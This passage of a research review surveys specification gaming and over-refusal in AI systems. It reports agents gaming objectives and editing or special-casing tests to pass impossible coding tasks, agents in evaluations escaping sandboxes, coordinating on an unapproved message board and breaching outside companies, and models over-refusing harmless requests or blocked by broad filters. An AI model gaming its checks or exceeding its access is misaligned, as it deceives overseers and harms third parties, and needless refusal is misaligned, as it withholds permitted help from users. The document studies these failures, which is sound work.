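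### Is the trouble in specifying, or in refusing to revise?

Spizzirri himself argues instead that a specification becomes a trap when it closes, meaning that it stops changing in response to the process it governs. He bases this on three philosophical claims: facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, values such as liberty and equality can't be weighed on a common scale, and a capable system changes the world so that the concepts in its specification no longer fit.

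He illustrates the last claim with consent. Designers train an assistant to get its users' approval before it does anything important. At the time, approval and free choice are nearly the same. Then the assistant becomes part of people's lives, and they grow attached to it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still obeys its constraint, but the constraint no longer protects what the designers cared about. They couldn't have written down the distinction between approval and free choice, because it didn't matter yet.

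One remedy is to keep updating the specification. Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction, but says that current updating only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, and that updating more often makes no fundamental difference. He wants systems whose values, and the concepts they use to express them, change continuously through interaction with people.

The four-attribute recommendation system suggests that Spizzirri underrates how much the frequency of inspections matters. The system's proxy was fixed between inspections, yet frequent inspections were enough to stop the system at the best possible state. The example assumes that the four attributes keep their meaning and that the person can recognise a loss, and both assumptions fail in his consent case.

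Revision also comes too late for some errors. If the first mistake deletes the customer records, changing the rule afterwards doesn't restore them. The key-value store's specification lacked a requirement from the start, before the world had changed. Designers can reduce the harm from such failures of the original specification only by testing first, limiting what the system can do or making its actions reversible.

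Spizzirri acknowledges several of the dangers of open specifications. A system that revises its own values might drift away from human ones or be manipulated, and it would be at least as hard to verify as a system with a fixed specification. People would have to monitor its development, and their monitoring rules could themselves become a closed specification. He also partly accepts the objection that "open specification" is so far a placeholder for a solution, and he agrees that a closed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside.

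## What have AI systems done with options their designers left open?

Researchers have long told each other stories about AI systems doing things nobody had thought to rule out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16 of them, the scientists involved give their account in print for the first time. The other ten come from papers, blog posts and public interviews, and Dharna and colleagues sometimes contacted the people involved for details.

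These accounts describe behaviour that appeared while researchers were working on something else, so they exclude most tests staged to see whether a system would misbehave. Some describe successes, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no expert had expected. The others show that designers leave open options they would never accept. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because runs in which nothing odd occurs and exploits that nobody notices produce no anecdotes.

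### Flawed objectives and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues sort the unwanted behaviour into two overlapping groups. In one, the objective is flawed, so a system can stay within the rules and score well by doing the wrong thing. An agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and did not finish the course, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

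Replacing the score with a person's judgement doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, people watched video of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

In the other group, the objective may be reasonable, but the environment lacks some of the constraints the designers intended. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, without the capacitors that usually set the rhythm. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The researchers wanted a self-contained circuit, but nothing isolated it from outside signals.

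Whether a fault counts as a weakness of the environment or a flaw in the objective depends partly on how the designers repair it. In one set of experiments, agents that were meant to learn to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II left the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then fought for them, and their reward went up. The designers stopped this by changing the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a weakness of the environment. If the designers had penalised the behaviour instead, it would have counted as a flaw in the objective. The behaviour was feasible and unacceptable in either case, but only changing the boundary makes it impossible.

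### Exploit, patch, new exploit

In 2020, Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. They rewarded the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, and gave the hiders a head start.

In a hide-and-seek simulation whose first playground had no boundary, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going outside it, presumably in case the agents found a way through.

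Play then developed as the researchers had hoped. The hiders barricaded their rooms with blocks, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so the seekers learned to jump from a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. The hiders found that the outer wall, which kept the agents in, did not always stop ramps. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

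This only loosely resembles the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern, since riding a box is not a variant of running away. Each exploit used a different defect, and the agents found the later exploits only after the first patch had made the game harder to win. A stricter simulator might also have prevented barricades and ramp jumps, which nobody had specified either but which were the inventions the researchers wanted.

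A flaw in an environment can also go unnoticed until an optimiser searches thoroughly. One task in the dungeon game NetHack requires an agent to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle. An agent built by Klissarov and colleagues in 2024 passed a record 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made every creature on the screen change shape at random, and the program that checked for success accepted anything nearby that looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit in the same environment. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that theirs explored more deeply because a language model had supplied part of its reward.

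### A limit that hid a working gait

Removing a limit can reveal behaviour that designers welcome. Researchers who train simulated humanoid robots to walk usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because without the rule a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash about on the floor, and training would penalise the good steps for some of the thrashing.

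Batra and colleagues removed the rule in 2024 to find as many different gaits as possible. They classified gaits by the proportion of time each foot touches the ground, and had assumed it could not be zero. The robot fell over immediately and learned to propel itself with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air, while its feet hardly touched the ground.

For Batra and colleagues, the height rule had wrongly excluded a working solution, but someone who wanted a robot to carry a tray upstairs would probably want the rule. Wrongly excluded solutions are hard to discover. In this case, every trial with the rule in place ended before the robot could try anything from the floor.

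### Tasks that cannot be completed honestly

Controlled experiments, unlike anecdotes, can measure how often AI systems use such options. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program's output, to contradict the written descriptions. If a description implies that a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. A program that follows the description can't pass, so every pass violates the specification, and Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but they were told to put the description first and leave the tests alone.

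One set of tasks came from SWE-bench and required repairs to real software with many files. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks when one value in the tests had been changed, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short algorithm problems with one changed value. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that recognised the test cases and treated them differently from other inputs.

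Cheating rates varied greatly with the instructions and tools. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%, but letting the model stop and flag the task for a human reduced it further, to 9%. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

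In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) applied the same design to newer models in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. Each model attempted every task six times, under different levels of pressure and with or without a notice that a human auditor would review its changes.

| Model | Developer | Cheated, out of 120 attempts | Explained the conflict clearly when it cheated |
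|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Alibaba | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 120 | 0 |

According to two AI judges, the models acknowledged the contradiction in their recorded reasoning in 454 of the 467 cheating attempts. Asking the models about shortcuts beforehand would not have predicted these results. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then took one in 86% of the coding tasks.

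However, the instructions told the agent to follow the description and also said that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed, without specifying which mattered more. In a follow-up, Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the description took priority, and none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating in the first experiment therefore depended on an omission that was easy to fix. The same fix may not be enough on harder tasks, since GPT-5 had similar instructions on the SWE-bench tasks and still cheated on 54% of the contradictory ones.

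In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) used seven SWE-bench tasks from *ImpossibleBench* to study what leads an agent to edit a protected test. Each task included a real bug to fix, and the agents could stop or ask a human for help. In some episodes, the agent read that another agent had edited the test and had or had not been punished for it. In others, it read a forged message that a human had authorised the edit.

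Across 202 usable episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents edited a protected test only three times, always after the forged message. Gemini made one of the edits and undid it on the next turn. GPT-5.6 Sol made the other two, in seven episodes with a full set of command-line and editing tools. It made none in seven episodes with a more awkward editing tool, although the edit was feasible with both. This difference could easily be chance, since two edits placed at random among the 14 episodes would both fall in the seven with the full tools about 23% of the time.

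Zhang's low rate is compatible with the high rates in the other two studies because Zhang told the agents at the start that the tests were contradictory, and counted only edits to protected tests. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited a test in Ozer and Nti's study either, and all 103 of its violations were programs written to satisfy the wrong test.

### Tasks that look achievable

An agent's behaviour on an impossible task is hard to interpret, because the agent may reasonably try to repair a task that is obviously broken. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks that look achievable and contain an opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent has to work out a photograph's location from visual clues, and the image's metadata point to a file with the answer. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

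The average cheating rate across ten task categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission and opened the file in its next step.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research episodes but averaged 5.6% across the other nine categories. The averages also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general one. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

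All these tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so the rates found on them don't apply to ordinary work. Benchmarks meant to measure skill are somewhat closer to ordinary work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compares successive models on matched tasks that they appeared to pass. On 104 such tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, it classes 2 of GPT-5.1's passes and 71 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as reward hacking. The rates then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison did not equalise the agents' access to the network or to each project's version history, so some of the differences may come from what was feasible in each run.

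METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. (METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish this.) *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models three times on each of twenty tasks and observed attempts at reward hacking on all but two tasks. Those two were among the easier tasks by the paper's measure, which is consistent with agents taking shortcuts when honest work is difficult.

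High rates of reward hacking are not inevitable, even for capable models. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in experimental research, flagged none in the official submissions of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. The paper attributes this partly to prompts and environments designed to limit reward hacking.

### Adding the missing constraint

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) compares a simulated robot's behaviour with and without an explicit constraint. The robot has 40 steps to clean a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells and a bin in one. Its reward is based on a sensor's count of cells with no visible dirt. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug, which takes one action and gives the same sensor reading.

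An agent trained on the sensor's reward covered two pieces of dirt and put none in the bin. A second agent received a penalty each time it covered dirt, and another penalty if it was still carrying dirt at the end. It covered no dirt and put two of the four pieces in the bin. The sensor read 23 for both agents, so a designer who looked only at the sensor could not have told them apart.

Osei proves that, in this small world, the rise in the sensor's count equals the number of pieces in the bin plus the number of penalised acts. If designers enforced a limit of K penalised acts, the number of pieces in the bin would therefore be at least the rise in the count minus K. For example, if the count rose by 4 and the limit was 1, at least 3 pieces would be in the bin. The published figures for the first agent don't quite fit this result. The count starts at 20, so a reading of 23 means that three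 pieces of dirt disappeared from view, but the paper's check of the formula lists only two.

The constraint may also account for less of the difference between the agents than it appears to. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the first, and learned partly from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its performance then fell back towards that of the first agent. Osei reports only one final run of each agent, on one layout. Because the constraint was a penalty, covering dirt remained feasible. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when designers penalise a loophole they already know about, which is easier than finding one.

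Removing an option can change a model's behaviour more than telling the model not to use it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six older models to open a set of files one at a time, without scripts or helper agents. None complied in any of 60 sessions under default conditions, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure every time before ignoring it. Compliance rose to about 75% when Shin removed the tools for delegating the work. Part of this rise is automatic, because a model without the shortcut has to open the files one at a time if it reads them at all.

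### Outside systems that agents could reach

In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI, agents escaped their sandbox and reached the internet. According to Phan and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's report, agents with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

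Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the case independently for METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. They reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them rather than to steal the answers, which would mean they were pursuing their proxy objective.

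The agents were sharing information, so their decisions were not independent, and the whole incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore does not mean that an agent has a 58% chance of attacking an outside company. Estimating a rate would also require a count of comparable evaluations in which agents could have done the same and did not. The incident does show how bad the worst case can be, since the behaviour that the designers had wrongly allowed included breaking into another company.

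On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluations were supposed to test the models' skills, but the models could reach other people's systems. Ozer and Nti mention another case, made public in September, in which an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare website without being told to.

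OpenAI and Anthropic both responded partly by stopping work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training for models it planned to deploy. It did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned and to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. A pause prevents further incidents while it lasts, but afterwards an agent's permissions and network access determine which systems it can reach.

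## How much acceptable behaviour do constraints shut out?

A break-in at another company leads to an investigation, but when an AI system refuses a harmless request, there is usually nothing to investigate. The user rephrases the request, tries another system or gives up. Language model researchers call this error over-refusal and measure it by sending a model requests it should answer.

### Pairing harmless prompts with harmful ones

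A useful test needs both harmful and harmless requests, because with only one kind a model could score perfectly by always refusing or always answering. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. A pair might ask how to kill a frozen computer program and how to kill a neighbour. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse both. Another benchmark, OR-Bench, contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

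In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used these and two other benchmarks to audit 21 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Two of the larger models also acted as judges, classing each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. Here are the results for five of the models on OR-Bench, according to one judge.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
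|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused about 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen-2.5-7B, including a request for help creating a website for "debatable content" with a focus on freedom of speech. It still gave slightly more unsafe answers than Qwen. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures.

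Across all 21 models, the correlation between refusing acceptable requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to how often it gives in to harmful requests. That is a little too strong, because a sample of 21 is compatible with any correlation between about −0.46 and 0.41. The judges also agreed much better about over-refusal than about which answers were unsafe.

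Even a correlation of zero across models would not show that a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other. A good spam filter lets through less spam than a bad one and also blocks fewer legitimate emails, but making either filter stricter will still block more legitimate emails. Comparing different models mixes differences in quality with differences in strictness. Seeing the trade-off requires changing the strictness of a single model.

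An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

### The newest rates

Those models are small and fairly old. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives both error rates for the company's recent models. The test prompts cover seven languages and 16 policy areas, such as illegal drugs and targeted violence. Anthropic tested each model both without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and with the claude.ai app's system prompt, which includes safety instructions.

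| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

This comparison wasn't possible in the 21-model audit. In all four models, the safety instructions reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal. Fable 5.1 with its system prompt made fewer errors of both kinds than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with theirs.

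For Fable 5.1, the system prompt prevents 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and adds 34 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. Most people who ask about sensitive subjects have no bad intentions. If fewer than about one in fifteen requests on these subjects is harmful, the system prompt causes more unnecessary refusals than it prevents harmful answers. It may still be worth using, because one harmful answer can do more damage than many refusals.

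Anthropic's figures come from its own prompts and its own grading, which it describes as deliberately conservative. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic flagged responses of this kind as harmful. A nurse at a needle exchange might consider that answer acceptable, or even the best available. If so, a system prompt that prevents it shuts out acceptable behaviour without raising the over-refusal rate, which counts only refusals of prompts that Anthropic classed as benign.

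### Filters that the rates leave out

Anthropic ran these tests without the separate filters it applies to the public versions of its most capable models. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, these filters covered biology, cybersecurity and the development of rival AI models. If a filter flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 soon answered the same question normally. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz roughly estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries set off the filters, which is more than eight times the highest over-refusal rate in the table for the same model. The two rates measure different losses, because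 a user whose question goes to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

Mowshowitz defends the filters by arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 to the public without them, so users would have been sent to Opus 4.8 for all of their queries instead of 5%. The size of this error depends on which alternative was really available. If users could otherwise have had an unfiltered Fable 5, the filters shut out a good answer about protein, but if they could not have had Fable 5 at all, the filters let them use it for 95% of their queries.

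Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes the higher trigger rate to a wider safety margin, which it chose because the model is better at hacking. Anthropic therefore blocks some harmless behaviour to protect against its own errors. For example, one rule blocks searches for security flaws in compiled programs but allows them in source code, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Anthropic acknowledges that this rule also stops people who have innocent reasons to search a compiled program.

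### Do newer methods reduce both errors?

Many researchers who propose a new safety training method now also report how often it makes models refuse harmless requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) presents a method that trains models to decide whether a request is safe before they start writing out their reasoning. Its tests used 500 ordinary instructions and a standard set of harmful requests. Of two earlier methods, SafeChain refused few harmless requests but gave limited protection, while R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones than SafeChain did. The new method struck a better balance than either, although it still refused a non-trivial share of harmless requests in some settings.

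The paper ranks the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were justified. This score depends heavily on the mix of requests, so a method that scores well in a test may still refuse too many harmless requests in ordinary use. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the model's F1 score is 0.90. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, eleven of every twelve refusals are mistakes and the score falls to 0.15.

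*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) tested its method, SafeReAct, on XSTest's harmless prompts and reports no over-refusal problem. The original models also refused most of the prompts that the treated models refused, such as requests for a political position. This suggests that SafeReAct adds little over-refusal, but the original models may already over-refuse. The test counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss responses that politely avoid the question.

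Results from developers are just as mixed. Anthropic found that, on coding requests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more acceptable ones. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. A better system can therefore reduce both errors, but making a given system stricter still increases over-refusal.

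### A cap that forces a wrong answer

A constraint can also let a system answer a question but rule out the right answer. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, describe a system that estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care. A safety rule caps the probability the system may report in some situations, such as when the patient's records are incomplete.

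Suppose the cap is 50% (the paper gives the formula without numbers). A patient whose true probability is 90% then gets a score of 50%, and so does one whose true probability is 55%. The task is harmless, but the system can't report the right figure even if it has worked it out.

Mguni and colleagues measure the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with true probability p and reported probability q, it is

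d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is measured in nats and is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise. For the patient at 90%, the best report the rule permits is the 50% cap, which gives an error of d(0.9‖0.5) = 0.37 nats. More data or a better model would not reduce it. If one patient in twenty is in this position, the average error over all patients can't fall below about 0.018 nats. Mguni and colleagues call such an error irreducible, which is true as long as the rule stays in place, but raising the cap to 90% would remove it.

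The harm depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If doctors immediately see everyone who scores above 40%, the cap changes no decisions. If their threshold is 60%, nobody gets urgent attention while the cap applies, including the patient at 90%. The cap was presumably introduced to prevent false alarms, but in this case it would also prevent true ones. The example is hypothetical, but any limit on how strongly a system may express a conclusion could have the same effect.

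### How far can a company shift a model's advice?

Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements applies the same measure to business advice. A company that uses a commercial model can change the prompt but not the training, which has already given the model a default answer to many questions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, models this as a limit on how far the company can move the model from its default. If p₀ is the model's distribution over recommendations under a neutral prompt, the behavioural feasible set contains every distribution p with

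D(p‖p₀) ≤ κ

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and κ is a budget that depends mainly on the vendor's training. (This set is not quite a feasible region as defined earlier, because training is a stated constraint rather than an enforced one.)

Suppose a model has two options, A and B, and by default it recommends B with a probability p₀ above one half. To reverse its advice, the company must push the probability of B below one half. The divergence grows as the probability moves further from p₀, so the cheapest place to cross is at one half exactly. The budget must therefore be at least

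d(½‖p₀) = ½ ln(½/p₀) + ½ ln(½/(1 − p₀)) = −½ ln(4p₀(1 − p₀))

This threshold is 0.51 nats when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. Each additional nine in p₀ adds about 1.15 nats. If the default probability of A is exactly zero, no finite budget is enough.

Park then tried to reverse the advice of four models in 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests show that contamination in a food product is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor the contamination, and option B is to stop and find the source. In every dilemma, Park expected a vendor's training to favour B. Each model answered 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding profits, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A. Park counted a reversal when a model chose B at least half the time under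 the neutral prompt but less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where B was the default | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama Instruct | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama models are the same small model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Park concludes that this training makes the model favour B by default and leaves it much less able to shift its recommendation.

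The published data support the first conclusion better than the second, because the base Llama model was close to indifferent. It chose B 49% of the time on average, and choosing each answer by coin toss would produce a "reversal" in about 44% of cases. The unequal numbers of eligible cases are not a problem, since the contrast is even sharper on the ten scenarios where both Llama models favoured B, with 20 reversals in 30 for the base model and none for the trained one.

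Averaged over all 20 scenarios, the threat of bankruptcy lowered the share of B answers from 49% to 32% in the base model and from 89% to 68% in the trained one. The trained model therefore shifted more in percentage points, and the difference was larger still in nats (0.17 against 0.06 on those averages). It rarely fell below 50% because it started so far above it. Training changed the model's default a lot, but it may not have reduced the model's capacity to move away from that default.

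The default also doesn't reliably predict whether a company can reverse it, though Park suggests it might. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose B in every neutral trial, but GPT-5 mini reversed 15 times and Claude Haiku 4.5 only once. In five of its reversals, GPT-5 mini went from always choosing B to never choosing it. Park also infers from cases without any reversal that "prompting harder" would not help, but he tried only three short, deliberately simple additions to the prompt. A company with a real reason for preferring A could explain it at length.

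Other features of the design make the results hard to generalise. Park wrote the scenarios and always listed A first, so a preference for one position would look like a preference for one kind of advice. The models had to answer with a single letter, which ruled out advice such as "B, unless the cash runs out". None of the four was among the most capable models even when Park ran the study. He also left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many scenarios, so the comparison omits the model that seems to have withheld acceptable answers most often.

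In a second study, Park asked the two Llama models to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, 50 times each. The base model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. Training changed the model's priorities but left its average weights almost as unequal as before. Their total difference from equal weights fell from 0.316 to 0.300, where a model that never varied its ranking would score 0.4.

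Park adds that balanced priorities are "not nearby", but his measure suggests they are. Even a model that never varied its ranking would be 0.14 nats from equal weights, about a quarter of the distance needed to reverse a 90% default. He did not test whether prompts could shift the rankings, so his study shows that the default changed, but not whether any ranking was out of reach.

Both studies measure rigidity, which is different from wrongly excluding acceptable behaviour. In one dilemma, elderly customers often buy add-ons they don't need, and one option is to redesign the sales process so that they buy more. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended it under any pressure. A sales director might call that a defect, but the customers and the vendor would say the constraint was working.

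In another dilemma, a supplier's working conditions meet the legal requirements but not the company's own standards, and a replacement would cost more. With the company months from bankruptcy, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended switching to the more expensive supplier all 50 times. Many reasonable managers would keep the supplier to save the business, and would think the model had shut out the better answer. The supplier's workers might well disagree. Park counts both cases as failures to reverse, so distinguishing them requires a judgement about which advice is acceptable.

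## How far can testing bound the gap?

Once someone has decided which behaviour is acceptable, testers can run a system many times and count its failures. A system that passes every test may still fail later. If it fails each task with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no test fails, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

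| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that passes 3,000 tests and then does a million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Its true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 passes can't show that. Measuring a low failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes about ten million runs.

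The limit applies only to the frequency of failures that the tests can detect, and frequency is only one measure of the gap. The key-value store that saved nothing passed every correctness test, and repeating those tests would not have revealed the failure.

The same arithmetic works for wrongly excluded behaviour. If a model answers all of 3,000 harmless requests, it probably refuses fewer than 0.1% of such requests. But it is hard to get a fair sample of them from usage logs, because people stop asking for things that a system usually refuses.

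### Making each test count for more

Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of varied tests. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, and none fails, they show a lot about those 30 prompts, but they only limit the share of all prompts that reliably cause failure to about 10%.

Kim and colleagues found that failures can be heavily concentrated on particular inputs. On one template for arithmetic problems about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by a small OpenAI model occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. They used importance sampling, which tests failure-prone inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the problems but 50% of the tests, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. It works only if the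 search finds some failures to learn from, and they left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures.

Failures can also depend on chance, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it produced 10,000 varied answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

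Some of this rise may be due to mistakes by the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. Its false-alarm rate was probably lower, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

A low risk for one wording of a request doesn't guarantee a low risk for another. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings.

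Any failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts generated by a mathematical formula. The formula makes the distribution exact and repeatable, which is useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

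### Choosing a design from sampled constraints

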